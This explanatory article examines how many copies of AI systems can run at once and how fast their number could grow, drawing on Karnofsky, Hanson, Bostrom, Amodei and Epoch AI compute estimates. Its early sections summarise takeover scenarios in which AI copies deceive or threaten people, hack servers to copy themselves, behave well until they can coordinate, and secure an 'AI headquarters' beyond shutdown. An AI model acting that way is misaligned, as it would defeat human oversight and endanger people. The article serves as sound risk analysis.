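# Copies of AI systems: how fast their number can grow, and whether numbers win contests

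## The argument that AI could win by numbers alone

The argument from numbers is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could defeat humanity because there could be so many of them, even if no single system were smarter than a capable person. A company that has built one AI system can run many copies of it on different machines, each with a different task. Human populations take decades to double, but a population of AI systems could grow about as fast as someone can find computers for it. Writers have drawn conclusions from this that range from falling wages to the military defeat of humanity.

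### Training once, running many times

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units and the connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights together make up the trained model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by an international panel of experts, developers train a network by feeding it billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The first stage of training uses the most computing power and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

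Inference means running a trained model to get output from it. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are a little shorter than a word on average, and it generates its answer one token at a time.

Once a model is trained, its weights are a file. Anyone who has the file can duplicate it for almost nothing, and the duplicate has every skill of the original. Some developers even publish their weights for the public to download. But running the model takes computation for every token, on chips that someone has to buy and power. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom write in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that exact reproduction of software is easy and fast, "provided computer hardware is available". So the number of copies (a copy being one running stream of work by a model, with its own task) depends on how much hardware there is and how much of it each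 copy uses.

The computing power that each copy uses can go up as well as down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from letting models compute for longer when they are used, for instance by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. This makes each copy more capable, but it also takes up more of the hardware's capacity.

Training a model takes vastly more computing than running it once, and the argument from numbers depends on that gap. After months of training a model, the owner of the chips can use them to run copies of it.

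### Karnofsky's argument

The best-known statement of the argument is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, on his blog Cold Takes. He uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

He asks the reader to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AI systems that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity, and then asks who would win. He leaves the question of whether the systems would be hostile to later essays. In a footnote, he suggests that they could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to one another.

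He assumes AI systems that have no bodies and can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. They are not "fundamentally or drastically more intelligent" than people, though he allows that each might match an unusually well-paid professional, such as a scientist, a software engineer or a quantitative trader. "Human-level" here therefore means the level of a good specialist, not the average person.

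Karnofsky estimates that whoever trains the first AI system with human-like skills could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, which he puts at 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. To approach parity, that population would have to grow, and he describes two ways it could. Copies that do skilled work can earn money to buy or rent more hardware, and copies that do research can find ways to run more copies on existing hardware. Each addition speeds up the next, and he thinks the population could quickly reach billions. He writes that once something with human-like skills and hostile aims has a population in the same range as humanity's, "we've got a civilization-level problem".

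An appendix sketches how a large population of copies might use its numbers to win. The copies could recruit human allies by promises, threats or deception, make money in financial markets, look for security holes in other people's computers, develop weapons, and equip factories to build robots. Eventually they would need servers and property that nobody can shut down, which he calls an "AI headquarters", and he expects a large population to find a way to get them. In one scenario, people make most of the copies themselves because running AI is profitable, and the systems behave well until they see a chance to act together, much as the participants in a revolution do. In the other, people deliberately keep the numbers low, but one system breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself and builds up from there. He asks readers who find this far-fetched to imagine a huge, fast-growing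 population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the Internet.

### The contrast with superintelligence

Most arguments that AI could destroy humanity depend on how able the systems are, and their number hardly matters. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, breaks pessimists' reasoning into chains of steps. In 14 chains, from 12 speakers, vastly more capable systems with goals of their own displace humanity. In another six, from four speakers, people cannot control a far more intelligent entity because it can predict and exploit them. Karnofsky summarises the same tradition before departing from it. In that tradition, an AI system designs a better AI system, manipulates human psychology, makes plans no person could have thought of, and invents weapons that are cheap, quick to build and stronger than any army, so one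 such system might be enough.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini call the first route "supercapability" and the second "supernumerosity". They say that sheer numbers might let AI systems seize a great deal of power if the systems cooperated. They add a third route, in which people willingly hand over power because the systems are useful, as when a military gives AI control of its drones. Karnofsky's first scenario also involves this route, since people have already placed AI throughout the economy before any conflict begins.

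Someone who doubts that machines will ever go far beyond human intelligence can reject the argument from superintelligence, but that doubt alone does not answer Karnofsky's argument. Karnofsky, however, has to assume three things that a believer in superintelligence does not. The copies must have a great deal of hardware, the work must be divisible among many of them, and they must act toward the same ends.

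### Earlier and later versions

Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, worked out much of the population argument for a different technology in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). The paper considers "uploads", computer models of particular human brains accurate enough to behave as the originals would. A copy needs no childhood or professional training, so the population could grow as fast as factories could make hardware, as long as someone paid for it. In Hanson's example, an uploaded contract lawyer agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn a decent living. Wages for contract lawyers soon fall to the lowest level that any such upload will accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of one person.

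Hanson's conclusion was economic, and he saw "no clear military implications" beyond the speed of the change and the general risks of upheaval. He also doubted that uploads would take over by force. Most societies, he argued, already contain groups that could seize power if they coordinated, but these groups rarely do. His example was that short people do not rise up against tall people, partly because they would wonder who would be targeted next and partly because they have tall friends. He thought violence was more likely between groups that live apart, and he advised against segregating uploads or treating them as property. Hanson accepted nearly everything Karnofsky later said about copying, but he doubted the coordination that Karnofsky assumed.

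Twenty years later, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing thinking system. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the chapter, explains that the collective form is especially good at tasks that divide into parts, and that it improves with more intellects or better organisation. The guide also gives an example in which speed helps more than numbers. A person who works at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a bit sooner than one.

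Bostrom also argued that digital minds could have goals that align well with one another because they are duplicates, which would explain the coordination Karnofsky describes. He added that any of the three forms of superintelligence could, over time, develop the technology to create the other two. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) found this claim odd and questioned it, but if Bostrom is right, a large enough population of human-level systems need not stay at human level.

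Several later works also started from copying but drew different conclusions. Shulman and Bostrom argued that digital minds could multiply exponentially, or faster, until some other constraint stopped them, because new hardware is worth building as long as its output pays for it. They were concerned with ethics, since a population of that size might have overwhelming moral claims on the world's resources. An earlier piece on Karnofsky's blog, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, applied the idea to economic growth and described an economy that doubles every year or every month once people can copy workers.

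The most prominent current version comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. His 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes "powerful AI", which he thinks might be only a year or two away. He writes that the resources used to train such a model could run millions of instances of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although slow software or the physical world might limit them. The instances could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs. He calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks the reader to imagine 50 million of them. He thinks this country would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. He considers whether it would choose to the key question, and he rejects the view that it inevitably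 would.

One large difference between Amodei's picture and Karnofsky's is that each of Amodei's instances is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. His "country of geniuses" therefore combines all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, and if it won, nobody could say how much its numbers had contributed.

### Six premises

Karnofsky wrote an essay for general readers and did not number his steps. Written out in full, an argument that numbers alone would bring victory needs six premises:

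1. *Existing hardware can run very many copies.* "Very many" has to mean enough to rival the people on the other side. In Karnofsky's version the hardware is whatever trained the model.
2. *The count can rise faster than opponents can respond.* The starting population is smaller than humanity, so the argument depends on growth through money and research, and on that growth outpacing laws, defences and any change of mind among the people who supply the chips.
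3. *More copies do proportionally more.* If one copy does a day's work in a day, a million copies do a million days' work. Comparisons between a population of copies and a human workforce take this for granted.
4. *The copies act as one side.* Karnofsky stipulates it. Without it there is a large number of AI systems but no army.
5. *The larger side wins.* This is the step from having more workers to prevailing over the people who have fewer.
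6. *Opponents cannot match or switch off the copies.* People own the machines and could run AI systems of their own. Karnofsky has brief replies on both points, the main one being that AI systems that side with each other would not balance each other.

Let *N* be the number of copies, *w* the work one copy does in a day as a multiple of what one person does, and *H* the number of people on the other side. The first two premises are that *N* can quickly become very large. The third is that the copies' total work is *N* × *w*, with *w* staying the same as *N* grows. The fourth is that all of this work is done for one side, and the sixth is that opponents can neither cut *N* nor add copies of their own to *H*. By the fifth premise, the copies then win if *N* × *w* is greater than *H*. If the copies have human-level skill and work at human speed, *w* is 1, so they win if they outnumber the people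 on the other side. If they run ten times as fast, *w* is 10, and a tenth as many copies are enough.

### Three conclusions

People who make or attack this argument often have different conclusions in mind, and evidence that sinks one of them can leave another untouched.

The strongest claim is that the side with more workers of equal skill wins any contest. This requires the third and fifth premises to hold for every kind of work and every kind of conflict, so one clear exception refutes it. The exception would be a kind of contest in which a larger side, equally skilled and fully united, loses to a smaller one because of how that contest works.

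A more modest conclusion is that numbers win some decisive contests, those that leave the loser unable to recover and let the winner settle everything else. Control of the world's computer networks might be one, and a race to develop a new weapon might be another. A single counterexample would not refute this conclusion, which requires only one decisive contest that numbers win. A critic would have to show, for each plausible candidate, that numbers do not settle it or that the copies could not become numerous enough before their opponents reacted. Karnofsky's claim is closest to this modest conclusion. He says that AI systems "could" defeat humanity and that superior numbers and resources would give them "the advantage", which does not guarantee that they would win every kind of fight. At one point, though, he goes further and writes that what matters is "the total number and resources of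 AIs vs. humans".

The weakest conclusion is that, other things being equal, a side with more copies has a better chance of winning than it would have with fewer. To refute this, a critic would have to show that extra copies don't raise the chance of winning, perhaps because they add nothing to the work or get in each other's way. The claim would be true even if extra copies raised the AI side's chance only from 1 percent to 2 percent, which would still leave it very likely to lose.

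## What a copy is, and how many can run today

The first premise of the argument from numbers is that existing hardware can run very many copies. Whether it can depends on what counts as a copy. People use the word for at least five things, and the totals can differ by factors of thousands.

### Five meanings of "copy"

A weights file on a disk is a copy in the most literal sense, but it does nothing except take up storage. A company that duplicates the file a thousand times has a thousand backups, but this doesn't increase the number of AI systems it has working.

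To use the file, an operator (the company or person who controls the machines) loads it into the fast memory of one or more chips. Engineers call a loaded set of weights an instance. Instances are expensive because a large model can fill much of a chip's memory or need several chips. An instance does work only when it has requests to answer.

A loaded model works by producing text for a task. Each stream of work has its own context, which is everything the model has read and written on that task so far. One stream can draft a contract while another using the same weights debugs a program, and neither has the other's text unless someone passes it along. A running stream is the closest thing here to an individual worker, and it is what Karnofsky means by "copy" in his argument. The number of copies is the number of streams running at the same time.

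An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Some websites let agents sign up for accounts as people do. Reports that a site has a million agents usually refer to accounts, but an account is a database entry that can exist without any model operating it.

A worker-equivalent is the amount of AI output that matches one person's working day, on tasks the AI can do. A copy that needs twenty attempts at every task may count as a small fraction of a worker-equivalent. In the notation of the six premises, *N* is the number of copies and *N* × *w* is the number of worker-equivalents.

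### How one loaded model runs hundreds of copies

To produce a token, a chip has to move the model's weights from its memory into its processors. With a large model, this transfer usually limits speed more than the arithmetic does. Operators therefore group streams into a batch. The chip moves the weights once, computes the next token for every stream in the batch, and then repeats the process. Adding a stream to the batch takes little extra time as long as there is memory for it.

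Each stream needs some memory of its own. As a model works through a text, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache so that it does not have to compute them again. The cache grows as the text gets longer. The weights take up the same space however many streams share them, but every additional stream needs another cache, so memory eventually limits the size of the batch.

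The copy count is then the number of instances multiplied by the average batch size. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, uses this formula to estimate how many AI researchers a leading company could run in 2027. In one of its examples, each chip holds one instance and runs 440 streams, so counting loaded models would give a number 440 times too small.

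### Idle agents and the Moltbook accounts

Suppose an agent wakes every half hour, spends a minute checking its owner's email, and stops. A copy exists only during that minute, while a model is running. Between checks, the agent is a text file of notes and instructions, which a model will read at the next waking. An idle agent is therefore a saved context that someone can turn into a copy, and 3,000 such agents amount to about 100 running copies on average. If all 3,000 woke at once, they would need 30 times as much hardware, or some would have to wait.

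Many real agents work this way. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) describes agents that run on schedules, keep memory files between sessions, and take their personality and goals from another file. These agents were on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that the developer Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026. One of the largest public claims about how many agents exist also came from Moltbook.

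Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents within days of its launch. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, and its report *Hacking Moltbook* put the number of people behind those agents at 17,000, or one for every 88 accounts. Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, claimed that his own agent had registered 500,000 accounts because nothing limited how fast anyone could create them, according to NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?* (2026). If so, one copy could have registered a third of the accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that Nagli also wrote that the site "had no mechanism to verify whether an 'agent' was actually AI".

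Most Moltbook accounts showed no public activity. The site later claimed more than 2.8 million agents on its homepage, according to a screenshot in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). But *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) counts only 175,036 agents that posted or commented in the site's first 61 days. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports a similar figure of about 185,000 active agents. So roughly one account in sixteen was publicly active.

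The number of copies running at once was far smaller still. By 29 March the site had reported about 16.6 million posts and comments, an average of just over three a second. If a model needed one minute to read a discussion and write each contribution, an average of about 190 copies were working on Moltbook at any moment. If it needed ten minutes, there were about 1,900. The number of copies running on Moltbook at once was therefore probably about a thousandth of the number of accounts, or less. Other copies were running elsewhere, because the agents also had other jobs, such as programming or personal assistance.

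Researchers disagree about how much of the activity came from people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) treats an irregular posting rhythm as a sign that a person is operating the account, and 36.9 percent of accounts had one. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* estimates from posting patterns and profile disclosures that people steered 15 to 20 percent of active posters to some degree. A person's involvement affects the copy count only if the person wrote the posts without using a model, because a model that answers a person's prompt is still a running copy while it answers.

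### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

An operator with a fixed stock of chips can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. Dean calculates both extremes for 1,000 chips of a kind he expected a leading AI company to design for itself by 2027. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory and can move 720 terabytes a second into its processors, about 200 times as much as an Nvidia H100, the most widely used high-end AI chip of 2024. The model has 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes at four bits each.

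To maximize the number of copies, he puts one instance on each chip. After the weights and some memory reserved for other purposes, 11 terabytes remain for the caches. He assumes that each stream has about 20,000 tokens of context and that 440 streams fit, which leaves 25 gigabytes for each. To produce one token for every stream, the chip has to move 5 terabytes of weights and 11 terabytes of caches, which it can do 45 times a second at 720 terabytes a second. The 1,000 chips therefore run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, for a total of about 20 million tokens a second.

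For the greatest speed, he spreads each instance over ten chips and cuts the batch to ten streams, which makes 100 instances and 1,000 copies. Each round of tokens requires only 5.3 terabytes of transfers because there are so few caches, and ten chips can together move 7,200 terabytes a second. So each copy gets about 1,350 tokens a second, 30 times as many as in the slow setting. But all the copies together produce only 1.35 million tokens a second, about one fifteenth of the slow setting's output.

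The fast setting produces less in total because fewer streams share each transfer of the weights from memory. In the slow setting, 440 streams share a transfer, and each token requires about 36 gigabytes of memory traffic. With only ten streams in the fast setting, each token requires about 530 gigabytes.

Between these extremes, speeding up the copies reduces total output much less. Dean expected the company to settle on running about 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second each in early 2027, using 4,000 of the chips. Together these copies would produce 69 million tokens a second. The same chips could produce 79 million if they ran the largest possible number of slow copies, so making each copy five times faster reduces total output by about an eighth. Dean says his calculation does not fully account for delays when chips communicate, though he doubts they would change the result much.

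The figure of 440 streams per chip also depends on the size of each stream's cache. A copy with a context of 200,000 tokens, which it might need for work on a large program, takes ten times the memory of one with 20,000 tokens, so only 44 such copies fit. Dean's number may be too high even for the shorter context. His model has 250 layers with 50,000 values in each. Storing two sets of those values for every token, as is usual, would take about 250 gigabytes per stream at four bits a value. That is ten times the space he allows, so the model would have to compress or share most of its cache.

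The number of copies a given stock of chips can run depends on how fast each one must be and how much it must remember. Dean estimates that 230 tokens a second is about 20 times the speed of human thought. At that speed, his 300,000 copies would do as much thinking per hour as 6 million people, if each of their tokens were as useful as a token of human thought.

### Estimates of how many could run

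Every estimate of this kind divides a supply of computing power by the amount that one copy or one worker-equivalent uses. The result depends heavily on how much each one uses, which nobody knows well.

Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million comes from a footnote to his Cold Takes post. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10<sup>30</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and that running it takes 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years of running time for one copy. Both assumptions draw on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that uses the human brain as a guide to how much computing such a system would need. Karnofsky's number for running the system is a tenth of the report's central estimate. If he had used the central estimate and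 kept the same number for training, the result would have been about 30 million years.

A copy-year is one copy running day and night for a year. The number of copies that 300 million copy-years allows at once depends on how long the training took. If the chips trained the model for a year, they can then run 300 million copies at a time. Training the same model in three months takes four times as many chips, which can then run 1.2 billion copies.

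Karnofsky was describing a hypothetical training run in about 2036. Dean, writing in 2025, expected the leading company's training run ending in early 2026 to use about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. If each copy needed as much computing as Karnofsky assumed, that would be enough to run only about 1.3 million copies for a year.

Denain, Ho and Sevilla of the research organisation Epoch AI started from a real company's hardware in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025). From press reports, they estimated that OpenAI had chips equal to about 480,000 H100s for running models rather than training them. They estimated that these chips could perform about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a day in practice, and that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. That gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, they also estimated usage. People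 sent ChatGPT about 4 billion messages a day. Assuming 4,000 tokens a message, and a quarter as much again for business customers, the total is 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods, they arrived at 19 trillion.

To convert tokens into workers, they estimated the number of tokens in a day's work in two ways. The first used the speed of human thought, which they put at 380 words a minute. That is about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so 19 trillion tokens would equal 80 million workers. The second used results from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for an hour of human work. A day's work therefore took 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Their combined estimate was 7 million worker-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about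 300 million.

Epoch AI compared this with an older method, which divides the supply of computing by the computing power of a human brain. If the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, OpenAI's 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a day could run only about 100,000 brains. The article calls this around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is about 70. The comparison also counts 24 hours of computing a day for each brain, while the token method counts eight hours for each worker. With eight hours for both, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, and the token method's estimate is 20 times larger.

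A year later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) adapted Epoch AI's method to AI research. It assumed that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Models had used an average of 500,000 tokens on a set of AI research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours, so the paper estimated that the company could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. It gave a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

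| Estimate | Supply of computing | Use per copy or worker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, the training run of a future system | 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second | 300 million copy-years |
| Epoch AI, by speed of thought | 19 trillion tokens a day | 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million worker-equivalents |
| Epoch AI, by software tasks | 19 trillion tokens a day | 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 to 24 million worker-equivalents |
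| Brain method | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a day | 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second | about 100,000 brains |
| Chan and colleagues | 10 trillion tokens a day | 50,000 to 5 million tokens a day | 2 to 200 million worker-equivalents |

Karnofsky's estimate is so large mainly because of the size of his training run. The other estimates all start from roughly what OpenAI could run in a day, but differ on how many tokens a day's work takes. Chan and colleagues assumed half of Epoch AI's token supply and still got a larger central figure, because they took 500,000 tokens as a day's work, while METR's tasks suggest up to 8 million. Their 500,000 figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it is the number of tokens models used in a run of up to eight hours, whether or not they achieved what an expert would in that time.

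The brain method gives a low figure because, by this estimate, brains use far more computing than language models. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, 240,000 tokens take between 600 and 3,600 times less computing than a brain performs in a day. Language models may be very efficient, or their tokens may be worth less than human thoughts. Estimates of the brain's computing power are also very uncertain. With Karnofsky's figure of 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second instead of Epoch AI's 10<sup>15</sup>, the same chips could run over a million brains.

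None of these figures means that AI could now replace that many people. Tokens can be converted into working days only for tasks that the model can complete. Epoch AI says that its figure of 7 million applies only to tasks that AI can already do. Chan and colleagues describe what today's hardware could support once AI systems reach the level of expert researchers, and they note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete. Karnofsky and the users of the brain method assume that the software can do the job.

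OpenAI is also only one company. Dean forecast that the world's AI chips would equal about 18 million H100s at the end of 2025. If all of them had run models the way OpenAI's 480,000 did, Epoch AI's method would give about 260 million worker-equivalents. That is 5 percent of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at about 5 billion. Dean's forecast for the end of 2026 is 40 million H100s, which would give about 580 million worker-equivalents, or 12 percent, by the same calculation. Companies need many of these chips to train models or to recommend videos and adverts, so the real numbers would be lower.

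On the central estimates, today's hardware could run more worker-equivalents than any employer has staff, but far fewer than there are human workers, even if AI could do every job. For the first premise to hold against humanity as a whole, there has to be more hardware, or each copy has to need less computing power.

### How many are running now

Counts of running agents are much smaller than estimates of how many could run. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at a time on its most-used internal platform. Chan and colleagues mention roughly 1,200 agents in the cybersecurity evaluation that led to a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

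Anthropic's 30,000 is less than half a percent of Epoch AI's 7 million, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic counted agents its own staff were using on one platform and left out everything its customers run. A count of agents also doesn't measure how much each one does. One agent may spend most of an hour waiting for a program to finish, while another writes code faster than any person could.

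Epoch AI's token estimate gives a rough idea of how many copies run for customers. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. Producing that many would take about 4.9 million copies at 45 tokens a second each, or just under a million at 230. Most of those copies would be answering a single chat message and would exist for seconds or minutes. Millions of copies were therefore probably running at once by late 2025, but very few of them had a job that lasted a day.

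### When an expert is expensive to run

All the token-based estimates are based on the compute needed to run current models. The first systems to match the best human experts might have to compute for much longer, in which case far fewer copies could run. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, a post on an AI safety forum, raises this objection to Karnofsky's figure and others like it.

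The post's worked example starts with OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing, which was about $5 billion, or $570,000 an hour. If spending triples every year, it reaches about $15 million an hour after three years. The post assumes that a top human expert costs $300 an hour and that the first AI systems to match one cost ten times as much, so $15 million an hour pays for 5,000 of them running at once. They need no nights or weekends off, so they can work about four hours for every hour that a person works. That makes them equivalent to 20,000 humans, which is large for a research staff but tiny for a population.

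Nearly all of the difference from the larger estimates comes from the cost of an hour's work. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5 could do an hour of debugging for $1 to $10, while a programmer might charge $50 to $100. At $1 to $10 an hour, $15 million an hour would buy 6 to 60 million worker-equivalents instead of 20,000. But GPT-5 could already do debugging, and the post is about the hardest work, which AI can only just manage.

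The operator might not want 20,000 experts. If longer thinking makes a copy only slightly better, it could be more useful to run millions of less able copies that each use less compute, and save longer thinking for the few problems that need it. So a company may never use all of its chips for expert-level copies and find out how many it can run.

The usual reply is that the high cost won't last, and the post's author largely agrees. GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI trained roughly a year and a half after GPT-4, was about 100 times cheaper to run and perhaps about as capable. That works out to a roughly 20-fold drop in cost per year. The author admits to having picked a striking example, but expects faster progress once AI systems do much of the research themselves. If the same budget could run 50 times as many copies each year, 20,000 experts would become a million within a year. In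 the comments, the author suggests the scarcity might last three months or less.

One commenter concluded that in that case it would hardly matter. The author disagreed, because as costs fall and expert-level copies become more plentiful, the money that once paid for a system at the level of a top expert would pay for one well above it. This complicates an argument meant to hold without superintelligence, since by the time an operator can afford millions of expert-level copies, it may also be able to run a smaller number of systems that no human expert can match.

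## How fast the number of copies can rise

After training a new model, a company can go from running no copies of it to running millions within days or weeks by reassigning machines that other models have been using. After that, the number of copies can rise only as fast as the machines' capacity, which takes months or years to increase by adding chips or reducing the computation each copy needs. Karnofsky's argument depends on the fast growth for its starting population and on the slower growth to reach billions.

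### Taking over machines that already exist

Copying the weights onto the machines takes little time. The hypothetical model in Dean's forecast fills 5 terabytes. A machine that receives 10 gigabytes a second would have the whole file in a little over eight minutes. It can then pass the file on to another machine, so the number of machines with the model can double about every eight minutes. At that rate, 4,000 machines would have it in under two hours.

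A loaded model runs no copies until someone sends it work. A company with a popular chatbot can supply that work by sending users' messages to the new model. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's token output, one to five million copies were probably answering customers at any moment in late 2025. If OpenAI switched all of those customers from its old model to a new one overnight, the new model would have about that many copies the next morning.

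Other work has grown quickly too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2024 that the company was generating 100 billion words a day. Dean estimates that it processed an average of about 2 trillion tokens a day over that year, half read by its models and half written by them. Epoch AI's estimate for October 2025 was 19 trillion a day. The two estimates use different methods, but they suggest a roughly tenfold rise in about 15 months. Even so, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* concludes that a shortage of computing power is probably near if current trends continue, especially for agents that work with long contexts. In a shortage, a new model has customers right away, but running it means taking computing power from other models' work.

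The operator also has reasons to go slowly. A new model often needs more computation per token than the old one, and if it needs twice as much, the same machines run about half as many copies. A high price keeps many customers on older or smaller models. Chan and colleagues point out that companies also tend to use their newest systems internally before selling them. They suggest that governments consider having independent evaluators test such systems before internal use begins, which would further slow growth in the first weeks.

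A company can also gain computing power without any new chips being made, by taking over machines that another company has been using. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that the AI company xAI had been using for its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the site has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By Epoch AI's token method, that is enough for more than 4 million worker-equivalents. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for this site and part of a second one, and its total spending on computing was reportedly set to double from one quarter to the next.

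This kind of growth is very fast, but it stops once the model has all the machines its operator is willing or able to give it. It also adds nothing to the total number of AI systems in the world, because every machine the new model gains was previously running another model.

### What sets the ceiling

Four quantities determine how much work a model's copies can do at one time. In worker-equivalents, the ceiling is

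*W* = *C* × *s* × *e* ÷ *d*

Here *C* is the world's stock of AI chips, in H100-equivalents, and *s* is the share of that stock that runs this model. Inference efficiency, *e*, is how much work of a fixed quality a given amount of hardware can do, relative to today, so it starts at 1. The task's computing requirement, *d*, is the number of H100s that one worker-equivalent would occupy at today's efficiency.

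In Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, *C* × *s* was 480,000 chips, which supported 7 million worker-equivalents, so *d* was about 0.07. This means one H100 did the work of about 15 people on tasks that the model could do.

Because the quantities are multiplied together, the factors by which they grow multiply too. If the stock of chips doubles in a year and efficiency triples, the ceiling rises sixfold. But if people also start giving the model tasks that need six times as much computation, the ceiling doesn't change. The share *s* can't grow for long. OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than the world's, but a company's share can't exceed 100 percent. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two largest AI companies start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and expand a third faster than the world does. After five years they have about 80 percent, and from then on they can hardly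 grow faster than the total.

### The stock of chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can perform each second by the number an H100 can perform. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Chip companies seldom publish exact sales, so most of the database's estimates have 90 percent intervals whose upper end is about twice the lower end.

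By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Not all of them were running, because chips can sit for weeks or months before they are installed. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were in operation if the delay is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two.

In April 2025, Dean forecast a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, which was close. He expected the stock to grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million at the end of 2027. According to Epoch AI, it tripled in 2025. Dean's growth rate was therefore too low, but his starting figure for 2024 was higher than Epoch AI's, so the two errors nearly cancelled. He forecast that the leading AI company's stock would grow 3.4-fold a year. OpenAI, his example, went from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million in 2025, a little over fourfold, and Epoch AI expects about the same growth in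 2026.

More recent data put the world's growth between Dean's forecast and the tripling of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales grow at a steady rate for several years, the total stock comes to grow at the same rate. Sales grew about sixfold a year in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI also sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. One supplier, Broadcom, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of what the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

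Memory and the links between chips often limit how many copies a chip can run more than arithmetic does. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that accounts for both. By this measure, the world's hardware capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. Forecasts that count only H100-equivalents may therefore understate how fast the capacity to run copies is growing.

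### Memory, packaging, money and power

Dean splits his 2.25 into two parts. Each year, a unit of chip area gets 1.35 times as powerful, and factories produce 1.65 times as much chip area. Their product is about 2.2.

Two steps in manufacturing hold growth in chip production to a factor of 1.65 a year. One is advanced packaging, in which the Taiwanese company TSMC joins processors and memory closely enough for data to move quickly between them. The other is the production of high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking memory chips. Dean expects capacity for both to double each year, but he divides by 1.2 because he also expects the work to become harder, with more layers to stack and more faulty units. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that memory had grown to nearly two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components by May 2026. A shortage of memory directly limits the number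 of copies, because each copy needs memory for its own cache.

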